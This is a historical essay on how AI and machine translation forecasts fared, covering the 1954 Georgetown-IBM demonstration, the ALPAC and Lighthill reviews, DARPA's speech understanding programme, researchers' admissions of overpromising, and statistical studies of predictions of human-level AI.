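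### The translation demonstration of 1954

On 7 January 1954, at IBM's headquarters in New York, IBM and Georgetown University showed a computer translating Russian sentences into English. The story made the front page of the New York Times, and *The Georgetown-IBM demonstration, 7th January 1954* (Hutchins, 1994) calls it possibly the most influential publicity machine translation has ever received. The program had only 250 words and six grammar rules, according to *The Georgetown-IBM experiment demonstrated in January 1954* (Hutchins, 2004).

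Leon Dostert, who led the Georgetown team, told an audience including government officials that nobody could yet put a Russian book into a machine and get an English one out. But he predicted that "five, perhaps three years hence" electronic translation in important areas of several languages "may well be an accomplished fact" (Gabbett, 1954). He also pointed to the technology's value for national defence. The Defense Department, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) and the National Science Foundation then supported machine translation research for about a decade.

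Dostert's forecast should have come true by January 1959 at the latest. "May well be" suggests some doubt, and "important areas" is vague, but he clearly expected useful translation from more than one language. In 1962 the Georgetown team still needed people to correct its program's output. By 1963 it had installed systems for Russian at two nuclear research centres, so on a lenient reading Dostert was about four years late for one language, and much later for several.

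### How ALPAC compared machines with translators

In 1964 the three agencies paid the National Academy of Sciences to set up the Automatic Language Processing Advisory Committee (ALPAC), under John Pierce of Bell Telephone Laboratories. According to Hutchins's *ALPAC* (1996), two of the committee's members had worked on machine translation and become disillusioned.

In *Language and Machines* (1966), ALPAC chose to judge machine translation research by its practical benefits rather than as science, because those benefits had been the main reason for most of the funding. It then compared the Air Force's translation machine with the human translators the government could hire instead.

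| Method | Cost per 1,000 Russian words | Quality, in ALPAC's view |
|---|---|---|
| Translators on the Air Force's staff | $40 | Good |
| Outside contractors | $33 | Fair to good |
| Joint Publications Research Service | $22 | Fair |
| Machine output corrected by people | $36 | Fair |
| Uncorrected machine output | $8 | Unsatisfactory |

The Joint Publications Research Service, a government office that paid specialists to translate at home, promised 50 pages in 15 days. Documents took an average of 109 days to pass through the Air Force's machine system. The comparison also slightly understated the machine system's cost, because the $36 figure left out overheads and equipment.

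Uncorrected output was much cheaper, but it took longer to read. ALPAC calculated the saving per 1,000 words as

21.60 − 7.63 − 10 × N × (0.16 − 0.08)

Here $21.60 and $7.63 are the costs of human and machine translation, N is the number of readers, and $10 is the cost of an hour of a reader's time. A reader needs 0.16 hours for the machine translation and 0.08 for the human one. Each reader therefore adds 80 cents to the relative cost of the machine translation, which becomes the more expensive option at the eighteenth reader. One agency routinely made 175 copies of most translations. If someone read each copy, the machine translation would cost about $126 more than the human one for every 1,000 words.

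The result depends heavily on the assumption that machine output took twice as long to read, which came from ALPAC's own experiment. The committee also cited a test in which readers were only 21% slower. If that means they needed 21% more time, the machine would keep its advantage up to 83 readers. It would still lose at 175, but that figure counts copies, and ALPAC itself suspected that many translations went unread. On the other hand, the formula leaves out misunderstanding. In the test with the smaller delay, readers of uncorrected physics translations scored 29% lower on comprehension.

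ALPAC printed samples of machine translation that contained errors. The Russian word *luk* can mean an onion or a bow, and two programs put "onion/bow" in a list of plants. Another turned guinea pigs into "maritime piglets". The sentences from the 1954 demonstration read much better, and the committee called such early results "deceptively encouraging". Hutchins thinks this comparison was a major flaw, because the 1954 program only had to handle a restricted set of sentences, while the later ones worked on unprepared text and two were still experimental. The comparison was a poor measure of ten years' progress, but it does show why the demonstration was weak evidence for Dostert's forecast, since a program with a vocabulary of 250 words rarely has to choose between two meanings of a word.

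ALPAC concluded that there had been no machine translation of general scientific text without human correction, and that "none is in immediate prospect". It also saw little need for machine translation. The Joint Publications Research Service had 4,000 translators under contract and used about 300 of them in a typical month.

### After ALPAC

American machine translation declined gradually, although many accounts describe ALPAC as its end. Nelson (1967) reported in *Science* that the funding agencies had been losing faith and reducing funds for four or five years. Three university projects ended between 1962 and 1964, and Georgetown received nothing after 1963. After the ALPAC report, the National Science Foundation's information office dropped its direct support. Titus (1967) reported in *The Nebulous Future of Machine Translation* that the Air Force, which had provided almost half the money,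 had barely changed its programme by March 1967. Projects at two other universities lasted until 1972 and 1975. Hutchins nevertheless holds that the report stopped substantial American funding for about twenty years and made an interest in the subject almost shameful.

Government officials who managed the research had programmes to defend, but their criticisms of ALPAC were reasonable. They objected that it had used old data. Its newest material on the Air Force's system dated from November 1964, two years before publication. They also denied that translators were plentiful, and said the Air Force had advertised nationwide for two and found none. ALPAC had relied partly on an employment office's list of about 500 people seeking translation work, which included foreigners on visitors' visas and people who had not been tested on technical texts. At the Oak Ridge laboratory in Tennessee, 16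 to 20 scientists regularly used uncorrected machine translations because they arrived quickly.

ALPAC's total of $20 million for ten years of research was also too high, because it included computer equipment, unrelated linguistics and the committee's own costs. Hutchins puts American spending on machine translation itself closer to $12 million to $13 million.

Ross Macdonald, who directed the Georgetown project, replied in *Science* with a forecast of "freely usable" machine translation within four to five years. Titus reported the same forecast, but with the condition that a group as advanced as Macdonald's received $150,000 a year. The unconditional forecast was probably wrong, since a British reviewer found in July 1972 that later work had not undermined ALPAC's conclusion. The conditional version can't be tested unless such a group received the money.

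Nagao's *Japanese View of the Future of Machine Translation* looked back at the ALPAC report after about twenty years, when companies in several countries were using machine translation. It concluded that the report's forecast was wrong about both demand and technology, although its call for basic research was right. This test is harsher than the one the committee set itself, since the committee had spoken only of the immediate or predictable future. But the committee set no date for reviewing its judgement, and American funders acted on it for longer than the evidence of 1966 could justify.

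### Lighthill's survey

In September 1971 Brian Flowers, who chaired Britain's Science Research Council, approached James Lighthill, a Cambridge mathematician known for his work on fluids. The council was receiving more and more applications for AI research and wanted an outsider's opinion. Lighthill spent two months reading and consulting researchers, and finished his report in July 1972 (Lighthill 1972, in *Artificial Intelligence*).

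Lighthill divided the field into three categories. Category A was advanced automation, such as machines that read text or assemble products. Category C used computers to study the brain and nervous system. Category B, meant as a bridge between them, was "building robots". He used this term for any device or program that imitated human abilities without doing a useful job, including programs that played chess or moved imaginary blocks. He found respectable but disappointing progress in automation and brain studies. He thought that the bridge had failed and that this left little reason to treat AI as a single field.

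Lighthill's main technical argument concerned what he called the combinatorial explosion, in which the number of possible sequences of moves grows exponentially with their length. Suppose a program is stacking toy blocks and has ten possible moves at each step. There are 100 sequences of two moves, 1,000 of three and 10 billion of ten. A computer a thousand times faster could search only three moves further in the same time. But if knowledge about blocks lets the program ignore all but two moves at each step, there are only 1,024 sequences of ten moves.

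Lighthill concluded that faster computers would not make general-purpose programs work. Programs worked when people gave them detailed knowledge of one subject, as in DENDRAL, which worked out the structure of chemicals from laboratory measurements. The strongest evidence against him was Terry Winograd's program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which could hold a conversation about blocks on a tabletop. Lighthill praised it warmly, but noted that even this tiny world needed a large computer, and he expected the combinatorial explosion to defeat attempts to handle a much wider one.

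Lighthill wrote that people had entered the field around 1950 and 1960 with high hopes, and that no part of it had produced "the major impact that was then promised". He also noted that the published predictions had been bolder than most researchers' own expectations, and that their failure embarrassed the majority. Some respected scientists were still making such predictions in letters to him, writing of an all-purpose intelligence with human-scale knowledge in the 1980s and machines more intelligent than people by 2000.

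Lighthill suggested several motives for this enthusiasm. Computer manufacturers paid for chess programs because beating a strong player would help sell their machines. Scientists who depended on military agencies tended to "close their ranks" and avoid public disagreement, in the hope of increasing total funding for science. He also raised the possibility, which he called highly uncertain, that men built robots to make up for being unable to give birth. The argument about military money is much more useful because one can check it against what researchers say in private.

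Lighthill's survey is a weaker record of past promises than ALPAC's. He gave few figures, named none of the people who made the predictions and seldom said when a result had been due. The members of the Science Research Council had to rely on his impression of how disappointed researchers were.

### The replies

The council published the survey with comments from four scientists as the *Lighthill Report* (Lighthill, Sutherland and colleagues, 1973). Stuart Sutherland, a psychologist at the University of Sussex, defended the middle category as basic research with its own aims and described what AI had contributed to psychology. Roger Needham, a Cambridge computer scientist, broadly agreed with Lighthill, as did Christopher Longuet-Higgins of Edinburgh, who valued AI mainly for explaining the mind.

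Donald Michie, who had built up AI research at Edinburgh, had the most to lose. He defended his department, argued for more money for computers, and complained for years that Lighthill was unqualified, too hasty and unwilling to consult enough experts. Yet Michie had earlier drawn a similar map of the field for the same council, in which a bridge marked with a question mark joined automation and brain research. *What is science for?* (Agar, 2020), an archival study, concludes that Lighthill must have taken his map from Michie's, directly or indirectly.

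John McCarthy, one of the organisers of the Dartmouth meeting, thought the categories left out the main purpose of AI, which was to study how any solver, human or machine, can represent information and solve problems. A chess player has to look ahead whether its parts are neurons or transistors. McCarthy also wrote that researchers had known about the combinatorial explosion from the beginning, and that much of their work was on ways to reduce it. Lighthill had contrasted AI's failures with automatic landing systems, which used conventional engineering. McCarthy replied that these systems had radio signals and a clear runway, whereas landing on an unprepared dirt strip, perhaps with cows on it, would require AI.

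In 1973 the BBC televised a debate at the Royal Institution in London, where Lighthill argued against McCarthy, Michie and the psychologist Richard Gregory that the general-purpose robot was a mirage. Both sides accepted that no such robot existed, but they disagreed about whether research towards one was worth paying for.

### Scoring Lighthill's expectations

In 1986 a magazine printed an interview with Lighthill under the title "The development of AI has been very much as I forecast". He was judging his own forecast, and only 14 of the 25 years it covered had passed.

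| Expectation in 1972 | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| No general system that learns and handles a large body of knowledge | End of 2000 | Correct |
| Work tied closely to one application does best | 1997 | Largely correct |
| AI splits into automation and brain studies | 1997 | Mostly wrong |
| The bridge category loses prestige and then funding | 1997 | Impossible to score fairly |
| Poor prospects for commercially valuable machine translation | No date | Wrong by the late 1980s |
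| Machine reading of handwriting "completely out of reach" | No date | Wrong by the late 1990s |

Lighthill attributed the claim about general learning systems to people who had studied the research, but he clearly shared it. It was his most important forecast, and it proved much more accurate than those of the scientists who wrote to him, whose predicted dates, the 1980s and 2000, both passed without the machines they expected.

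Lighthill had reason to feel vindicated in 1986, because the commercial successes were expert systems built for narrow tasks. He was less accurate in predicting that AI would split into work on applications and work on the brain. Speech, vision and robotics became specialities, but AI survived as a field, and many of its researchers worked on neither. His prediction that AI would lose funding can't be judged fairly, because he made it in a report to the body that awarded the grants.

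Computer chess supports both sides. Lighthill put the best programs at the level of an English county club player. McCarthy replied that he had bet £250 that they would do better by 1978, and he lost when the chess master David Levy beat the leading program that year. But in May 1997, two months before Lighthill's 25 years ended, IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov. Deep Blue relied largely on speed and on human knowledge of chess, much as Lighthill had described. But its win also showed that faster computers could achieve a great deal despite the combinatorial explosion.

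As of December 2026, AI systems trained on enormous amounts of text can work on most subjects. They are close to the general-purpose program that seemed to Lighthill "as remote as ever". He refused to speculate beyond the end of the century, so they don't contradict his forecast, but they do count against his explanation. He was right that such programs would need a great deal of human knowledge, but programmers did not have to supply it subject by subject.

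### Did the funders want bad news?

Lighthill's review was less independent than it appeared. Agar found that the council gave Lighthill some direction before he wrote it. Bushell, an archivist at the Royal Society, gives a likely reason. Edinburgh and Sussex both wanted expensive American computers, and the council seems to have worried about the cost.

The steer may not have changed Lighthill's mind. Agar shows that Lighthill believed throughout his career that the best research was closely tied to practical problems. Anyone with this view would probably have approved of automation and doubted the value of programs that stacked simulated blocks. A council that wants to save money can therefore get a pessimistic review from an honest reviewer by choosing one whose known opinions make it likely. This is the same selection effect that favours optimistic proposals, working in the opposite direction.

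Reviewers also risk little by being too pessimistic, because if the funder stops the work, nobody finds out what it would have achieved. When a team promises too much, people eventually see the mistake because the team misses its date.

ALPAC fits this explanation less well. It asked for $2.5 million to $3 million a year for computational linguistics, the study of language with computers. By its own estimate, the government had spent an average of $2 million a year on machine translation and related work, so the committee was not trying to save money. If it was biased, it favoured its members' own kind of research, since they included linguists and a specialist in computational linguistics. The committee promised that such work would "ultimately" help with teaching, communication and translation, but gave no dates. Pierce described the need for this work in a separate statement after other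 scientists feared that the report might end support for linguistics as well as machine translation.

The reports' short-run forecasts show little pessimistic bias. ALPAC was right about the following years, and Lighthill was right about general systems for the rest of the century. Both were too pessimistic about particular applications, mostly in forecasts without dates. Two reviews are too few to show how funders usually behave, especially since these two are famous for being negative.

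Choosing insiders as reviewers would not solve the problem, as the friendly evaluations of Japan's Fifth Generation project showed. In *Comments on Martin Lam's Article*, an exchange from 1990, Sparck Jones and Lam considered Lighthill's review 17 years on. Lam defended the use of outsiders and complained that some public programmes had been evaluated by people who had benefited from them, partly because it was hard to find anyone who had not benefited and did not hope to. A funder could at least publish its instructions to the reviewer, as well as the replies.

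### How far Lighthill caused the cuts

Historians dispute how much the Lighthill report contributed to the decline in British AI funding. Bushell gives the traditional view, calling the report's impact "seismic" and writing that funding for basic AI research quickly dried up as a result. But Lighthill made no costed recommendations and expected the council to use other reviews as well. The council already had doubts when it approached him, so it might have made cuts anyway.

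Edinburgh also had internal troubles. Gregory left in 1970, and the remaining researchers quarrelled over administration and access to computers. The university was considering moving Longuet-Higgins's group into a separate department. In a 1982 letter that Agar quotes, Lighthill claimed that his report had helped AI at Edinburgh to flourish, because the university could reorganise the work while Michie "moved to the sidelines". His account is self-serving, but it suggests that some of the changes had more to do with one department than with the prospects of AI.

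Funding for AI can also fall without a review like Lighthill's. American researchers came under pressure to show practical results in the same years, and the American AI industry later had a slump. Lam cited a July 1990 newspaper report that market researchers had once predicted $4 billion in AI sales for that year, but that the latest estimates were only in the hundreds of millions.

Lam thought no one could test whether British AI would have thrived without the report. Karen Sparck Jones, a Cambridge computer scientist, pointed out in the same exchange that her university had about 25 times as many graduate students in biology as in AI, so AI's slow progress was hardly surprising. Lam answered that molecular biology had attracted so many people because it had delivered results. Both could be right, since a field with few researchers produces less, and funders then have a reason to keep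 it small.

The Lighthill report most likely gave a sceptical council a respectable reason for cuts it was already considering, and made those cuts faster or deeper. The Alvey programme restored large-scale British funding in 1983, a decade after the report, although nobody had yet built the general-purpose machine that Lighthill doubted.

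## What AI researchers said about their own exaggeration

Lighthill could only guess why AI researchers had made such bold predictions. Several researchers later gave their own explanations, but memories change, and people who have lost funding may want to blame their colleagues. How reliable each explanation is depends on who gave it, how long after the events, and whom it was about.

### Five statements

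In 1957 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, a deadline that computers missed by about 30 years. When the mathematician Richard Bellman objected soon after the prediction that such claims were "not scientific writing", they replied that they wanted to "induce some intellectual leaders in our society" to take notice of developments only a decade away. They did not admit to giving a date they didn't believe. Garvey (2018) argues in *Broken Promises & Empty Threats* that the predictions helped persuade DARPA to pay for their research.

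In 1982 Patrick Winston, who directed the AI laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), told *Fortune* that researchers had become "locked into ever-increasing exaggeration" when funding was hard to get. He said "we", including himself in the criticism. In the same passage, which Muehlhauser reproduces, he also feared that the new fashion for AI would end in disappointment, "as happened before". The timing was awkward because investors were taking an interest in the field. That year his laboratory and a Wall Street firm jointly sponsored a colloquium, where a partner in the firm gave the talk *Financing The Future* (1982).

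In *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), the transcript of a panel at a 1984 conference, Roger Schank of Yale admitted that he had missed his own forecast. He recalled that ten years earlier a fellow researcher, Eugene Charniak, had told him he was promising too much. Schank had replied that the problems were fun and that he thought he could solve them in ten years. "It's been ten years," he told the audience. "I haven't done them." He now suspected that fifty years might not be enough. Schank had given his ten-year estimate to a sceptical colleague rather than a funder, which suggests that he believed it.

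The roboticist Hans Moravec gave the fullest account of funding pressure, in Daniel Crevier's 1993 history of AI. As Garvey quotes him, many researchers were caught in "a web of increasing exaggeration". Their first promises to DARPA had been much too optimistic, and their results fell well short. They felt they could not promise less in the next proposal, "so they promised more". This fits the model of escalating promises. Moravec added that DARPA eventually decided to teach some of them a lesson and cut contracts worth $2 million a year to almost nothing.

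Moravec said "they" rather than "we", and he was 13 when DARPA opened its computing office in 1962, so he cannot have known about the earliest promises at first hand. He also did not accuse the pioneers of lying from the start. In his 1988 book, which Muehlhauser quotes, Moravec wrote that John McCarthy set up AI research at Stanford in 1963 with the "then-plausible" goal of building a fully intelligent machine within ten years. Together, his two statements suggest that researchers made an honest mistake and then felt unable to retreat from it.

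*Three Anecdotes from the DARPA Autonomous Land Vehicle Project* (Shapiro 2008) describes a different fault. Around 1985, Daniel Shapiro's firm called him in at the last minute to improve its proposal for DARPA's autonomous land vehicle. He recalls that the draft had 300 pages on the problem, the company and its management plan, but nothing on the technical approach. He concluded that the larger a project is, the poorer its technical proposal. DARPA may have received a better version after his work. Shapiro doesn't say that the firm promised anything too early, but without a technical approach, a funder would have had little basis for judging any date in the proposal.

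| Speaker | Date of statement | Events described | Approximate gap | Who is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simon and Newell | 1958 | Their own predictions of 1957 | Less than a year | Nobody, in their view |
| Winston | 1982 | Years of scarce funding, probably the 1970s | Up to 10 years | The field, himself included |
| Schank | 1984 | His promises of 1974 | 10 years | Himself |
| Moravec | By 1993 | Proposals up to the early 1970s | 20 years or more | Other researchers |
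| Daniel Shapiro | 2008 | A draft proposal of about 1985 | 23 years | His own firm |

### Whether the exaggeration caused the cuts

Winston thought scarce money had made researchers exaggerate, while in Moravec's account they exaggerated first and lost funding as a result. Both could be right if each funding cut led researchers to promise more in their next proposals.

Moravec's account fits the 1960s poorly because DARPA then asked for few promises, so laboratories had few earlier ones to live up to. The historian Thomas Haigh writes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'* (Communications of the ACM, 2023) that the agency supported well-connected groups without formal competition and without requiring specific results. The pressure Moravec describes is more plausible after 1969, when Lawrence Roberts took charge of DARPA's computing office and set up a formal AI programme. According to the National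 Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999), researchers then faced growing demands for interim reports and tangible results.

The council also reports that DARPA's AI money for Carnegie Mellon, MIT and Stanford did not "even diminish much" under the new regime. That is hard to reconcile with Moravec's account of contracts cut to almost nothing, but he may have been thinking of robotics, his field. DARPA did move money out of robotics in the 1970s, which hurt the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), the builder of a mobile robot called Shakey.

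At least one proposal from the period was restrained. In June 1973, Stanford's AI researchers asked to continue their work on speech with broader aims. *A Proposal for Speech Understanding Research* (1973) opens by claiming "considerable promise" of solving some immediate problems and providing a basis for later advances. According to Moravec's account, the boldest promises should appear in requests to continue existing work. A single proposal can't refute him, but DARPA's speech programme as a whole allows a better test because its goals were written down.

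### The speech understanding programme

Roberts started the programme in 1971 against the advice of a committee under John Pierce, who had also chaired the ALPAC review of machine translation. Roberts remembered Pierce saying that it would be impossible to make a computer understand speech. Roberts wanted a system that could handle 10,000 words spoken by anyone.

Roberts's advisers, who included Newell, recommended a vocabulary of 1,000 words, a quiet room, a limited number of speakers and a restricted subject. Roberts accepted an easier programme than he had wanted and committed $3 million a year for five years, intending to fund five more. The researchers had persuaded their funder to lower his ambitions, although Newell's university stood to receive some of the money.

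Carnegie Mellon's Harpy performed best. In about 1977, Raj Reddy, who helped build it, compared it with the original goals. The figures below are his, from *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding*.

| Goal set in 1971 | Harpy |
|---|---|
| A vocabulary of 1,000 words | 1,011 words |
| Fewer than 10% semantic errors, in which the system gets the meaning wrong | 5% |
| About 300 million computer instructions per second of speech | About a tenth of that |
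| Connected speech from many speakers | Connected speech from men and women, using sound patterns prepared for each speaker |
| A restricted task and grammar | Requests for documents, with a restricted grammar |
| Working within five years | First demonstrated in September 1976 |

Harpy combined its grammar, vocabulary and pronunciations beforehand into a single network, in which every path was a permitted sentence. As someone spoke, it kept the path that best matched the sounds, along with any close rivals, and dropped the rest to limit the number of possibilities. People had to stay within the grammar, because the network contained no path for any other sentence.

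Carnegie Mellon's Hearsay-II missed the goal, making 16% semantic errors with the same simple grammar and 26% with a more complex one. Reddy nevertheless wrote that its accuracy was similar to Harpy's. According to the National Research Council, nobody ever tested a third system, which SRI had developed with another contractor.

By Reddy's figures, Harpy met the goal on time. He called the project one of the few cases in AI where a five-year prediction came true on time and within budget. He was praising his own work, but he was also admitting that few other predictions in the field had turned out as well.

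Some DARPA managers thought the speech programme had failed. Nobody had worked out the details of the tests at the start, so managers and researchers could disagree about what the results meant. "Many speakers", for example, could mean a handful whose voices the system had been prepared for, or any member of the public. When DARPA returned to speech research in 1984, its managers and researchers agreed on the tests beforehand.

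DARPA let the programme end without funding the second five years. Harpy was demonstrated two years after 1974, when some accounts say DARPA cancelled the work because it felt deceived. In their history, Roland and Shiman attribute the decision to missed benchmarks. J. C. R. Licklider, an adviser to the programme who had also run DARPA's computing office, said in 1988 that the project had met its main objectives, "but that wasn't enough to save it", because it had not produced an impressive device. At the 1984 panel, DARPA's Ronald Ohlander said he thought the agency had sacrificed the programme to newer interests, though he had not been there at the time and was repeating what others had told him.

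The speech programme does not fit Moravec's story well. Its researchers chose a target they could reach, one team reached it, and they lost their funding anyway. The advisers had also judged the difficulty well. DARPA-funded systems that could handle 10,000 words from any speaker were running by 1993, about 17 years after the first programme ended. If the advisers had accepted Roberts's figure, the programme would have become another example of a wildly optimistic promise.

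It could also have taught researchers that modest promises are not rewarded. Licklider's explanation implies that meeting a written target mattered less than having something striking to show. A team that learned this would have had reason to promise something grander next time, even though its previous forecast had been accurate.

### Warnings during a boom

Money did not always make researchers exaggerate. In 1984, DARPA and large companies were spending heavily, and Schank told the conference that a DARPA official had complained to him of having more money than researchers to spend it on. Yet several leading researchers used the panel to lower expectations.

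Drew McDermott of Yale, the moderator, described a worst case in which, within five years, DARPA's vehicles did not work, Japan's Fifth Generation project failed, start-ups collapsed and nobody could get money for anything connected with AI. Some people already called this the "AI Winter". He thought it unlikely, but wanted researchers to prevent it by disciplining themselves and educating the public. He also asked how much of the gap between expectation and reality was researchers' own fault.

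B. Chandrasekaran of Ohio State criticised the belief that simple programs only had to be made bigger and faster to become powerful. One of his examples was "Let's run 30,000 rules". DARPA's plan had called for an expert system of that size the year before.

John McDermott of Carnegie Mellon was less worried. He doubted that customers would stop paying out of disappointment, because those he met were cautious and would be pleased with anything useful. He said he often described a "more positive or grandiose role" for a system than they did. He meant this as reassurance about the customers, but it also suggests that the optimism came from the researchers. An audience member disagreed, saying that companies with a lot of money to spend did have high expectations.

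Ohlander expected government funding to continue and probably grow. He was right for the next four years, as total federal spending on AI research rose from $106 million to $274 million, according to the National Research Council. But he also put the chances of another cut like the one to speech research at "nil", and in 1987 DARPA told its two main expert-systems companies to expect no further support. In a later column in Communications of the ACM, Haigh describes a two-decade slump after the boom collapsed. Drew McDermott's worst case did not fully happen, but even he had been somewhat too optimistic.

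The panel is limited evidence about funding proposals. The speakers were mainly addressing other researchers, and people who warn their colleagues against overclaiming may still write bold proposals themselves. Established academics also had their own reasons to criticise the boom, since companies were hiring away their students and a collapse could end their grants.

Muehlhauser concluded from the histories he read that most researchers had learned by the early to mid-1970s to guard against overoptimistic predictions. A collection of published forecasts contained only three from 1971 to 1992 about human-level AI or something like it, two of them by Moravec. But this caution concerned machines with general intelligence, and researchers who had stopped predicting those could still promise too much in a five-year plan. In the 1980s the excitement was about expert systems, and the researchers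 who thought DARPA's vehicle schedule too hard were still far too optimistic about what the vehicle could do by 1990.

### How much the admissions are worth

An admission is usually more credible when it harms the person making it. By this standard, Winston is more credible than Moravec, who criticized others. But admitting to exaggeration can be less embarrassing than admitting to a mistake. Researchers who say they exaggerated to get money imply that they knew better, which protects their reputation as experts. They may also remember doubts they did not have at the time. Schank's statement is the most convincing because he claimed no such foresight. He said that Charniak had warned him and had been right.

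The surviving testimony also comes from an unusual group. Haigh points out that the 1970s cuts fell hardest on a few elite laboratories, whose members were the most likely to give keynote speeches and write memoirs. Elsewhere the field was growing. The main American society for AI researchers had 1,241 members in 1973 and about 3,500 by mid-1978. Researchers at smaller universities, who had never had large DARPA contracts, may have felt much less pressure to keep making bigger promises.

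Some researchers were proud of their salesmanship. In 2007 Edward Feigenbaum said that his book about the Japanese threat "definitely helped sell" Strategic Computing.

None of the speakers identified a proposal containing a date that its author privately thought was too early. Winston and Moravec credibly say that some researchers felt pressure to keep promising more, but we can't tell from their statements how many years this took off anyone's timeline. Schank did give a duration, and he seems to have believed it.

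## Statistical studies of AI predictions

Researchers have made several large collections of dated AI predictions, mostly about human-level AI. If people with more to gain from AI name earlier dates than other people, the difference might show how many years the need for money takes off a prediction. But few of the predictions come from funding documents, so the collections can't show whether the same person gives an earlier date when applying for money.

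### Ninety-five predictions

Armstrong and Sotala used a database from the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI. Two of its researchers had searched literature published since 1950 and found 257 predictions. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI, which here meant a machine that could think about as well as a person.

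Armstrong reduced each prediction to one year. He used the year to which a predictor gave a 50% chance, if there was one, and the median answer for a group of experts. If someone predicted only a superintelligent machine, or one slightly below human level, he kept the date unchanged. Other cases needed more judgement. For example, "within thirty years", written in 1980, could mean a deadline of 2010 or a range with its midpoint in 1995.

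Of the 62 predictions by experts, 21 (34%) put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. So did 13 (39%) of the 33 predictions by journalists, writers and other non-experts. With samples this small, chance could easily produce the difference.

One popular explanation for the cluster is self-interest. A date twenty years away makes a researcher's work look relevant, and the researcher will probably have retired before anyone can call the prediction wrong. But non-experts such as journalists chose the same range just as often, which counts against this explanation because they do not need research grants. Journalists may have wanted to attract readers, but twenty years may also just sound reasonable to people who do not know the answer.

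Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death. They could estimate the predictor's life expectancy in 55 cases, and only 12 of the predicted dates fell within five years of the expected death.

Their third comparison is less reliable. The fifteen predictions that had already failed had roughly the same spread of time horizons as the full set, from which Armstrong and Sotala inferred that recent predictions probably suffered from the same errors. AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* explains why this doesn't follow. Suppose that in each of 1980, 1990 and 2000, three people predicted AI in 10, 20 and 30 years. By the end of 2010, six of the nine predictions have failed: all three from 1980, two from 1990 and one from 2000. Half of the failures are ten-year predictions, although only a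 third of all the predictions were. Failed predictions should therefore have shorter horizons than the full set if people's habits stay the same, so a similar spread in both probably means that habits changed.

Predictions from before and after 2000 differed little. The six made before 1980 all gave timelines shorter than the overall median of 30 years, which would happen by chance only 1 time in 64. Early public predictions may therefore have been unusually optimistic, though the sample is very small.

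### Who names the earliest dates

AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts, cut the database to 65 predictions. It removed duplicates, survey averages and predictions that the same person had repeated within ten years. It also tried to correct a bias in which predictions the collectors had counted. In one case, people had apparently been asked whether AI would come within 70 years, much later or never. The database recorded the first answer as a prediction of 70 years, and AI Impacts found that it left out the other answers.

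AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* groups predictors by the kind of work they do and records the first year by which each implied that human-level AI was more likely than not to exist. The table covers statements made since 2000.

| Group | People | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on human-level AI | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2030 |
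| Others | 6 | 2101 |

The researchers with the most direct interest in human-level AI named dates 18 years earlier than their colleagues did. But futurists were at least as optimistic, and most of them presumably had no laboratory to fund. AI Impacts also did not check whether the difference arose because the first group made its predictions earlier in the period. AI Impacts' *Group Differences in AI Predictions* reports a gap of only about five years between the most optimistic members of the two research groups, and at least sixty between the least optimistic.

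The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom found a smaller gap when they gave several groups the same questionnaire in 2012 and 2013. They asked when there would be a 50% chance of AI that could carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015) gives median answers of 2040 for 72 respondents at a conference on human-level AI, 2048 for 43 at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, and 2050 for 26 members of the Greek AI association. Only 10% of the Greek members replied, so those 26 may not be representative.

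If people publicly give earlier dates than they believe in order to attract money, similar people should give later dates in an anonymous survey. AI Impacts compared seven surveys with public statements by roughly similar groups. Three survey medians fell within the range of the public ones. Of the other four, three were later than the public ones, by 23, 11 and 7 years, and one was 2 years earlier.

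Money is a poor explanation for this pattern. The 23-year gap came from a survey of contributors to reports on new technologies, few of whom worked in AI. The +11 and −2 figures both came from interviews by the writer Alexander Kruel. AI Impacts counted these interviews as both a survey and public statements, so it partly compared some answers with themselves. The only clear comparison left is for researchers on human-level AI, with a gap of seven years. Because it compares groups rather than individuals, that gap may only reflect who chooses to speak in public.

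### A narrow collection with doubtful examples

Muehlhauser found that about 70% of the 65 forecasts came from three sources: the earliest AI scientists (5), a close circle of futurists from the 1990s (18), and Kruel's interviews of 2011 and 2012 (23). He puts another 29 in a category called "other", which would bring the total to 75. The correct figure for "other" is probably 19, since the first three counts add up to 46, which is 71% of 65.

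The people who collected the forecasts had worked for MIRI, whose co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky belonged to the circle of futurists. Most of Kruel's interviews appeared on LessWrong, a website MIRI created. Collectors who knew more machine learning researchers might have found quite different forecasts. Most early AI publications also gave no date for human-level AI, and sceptics had less reason than optimists to write one down.

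Some of the best-known early predictions are also less clear than they look. In 1960 Herbert Simon wrote that machines would be "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do". Muehlhauser doubts that he meant human-level AI, because Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem solving and some face-to-face services. But people can have a comparative advantage even in jobs that machines do better, as long as the machines' lead is smaller there than in other jobs. The context makes Simon's forecast about employment much milder, but his prediction about what machines could do had still not come true by 1980.

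The *Life* quotation of Minsky's three-to-eight-year forecast is much weaker evidence. Minsky denied it, and the article contained other errors. It called the computer pioneer Alan Turing "Ronald" and said the robot Shakey could explore the moon alone for months, although Shakey could barely get down a straight corridor. A researcher who had spent a lot of time with the reporter said that many of the quotations were imaginary or out of context.

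Minsky made optimistic predictions in his own words. In 1961 he said that "within our lifetime machines may surpass us in general intelligence", and in 1967 he was convinced that the problem of creating AI would be "substantially solved" within a generation. The first prediction is hard to score because it says "may", and the second was wrong if a generation is about 30 years.

The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines would be designing better machines by 1978. He revised his forecast in 1970, when he expected a machine far more intelligent than people around 1994, give or take ten years. Claude Shannon, who had signed the Dartmouth proposal, wrote in 1963 that machines taking over was a problem "a long way in the future". Muehlhauser thinks that a funder's analyst who spent more than 40 hours on the question in the 1960s would probably have agreed with Shannon rather than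 with Simon and Minsky.

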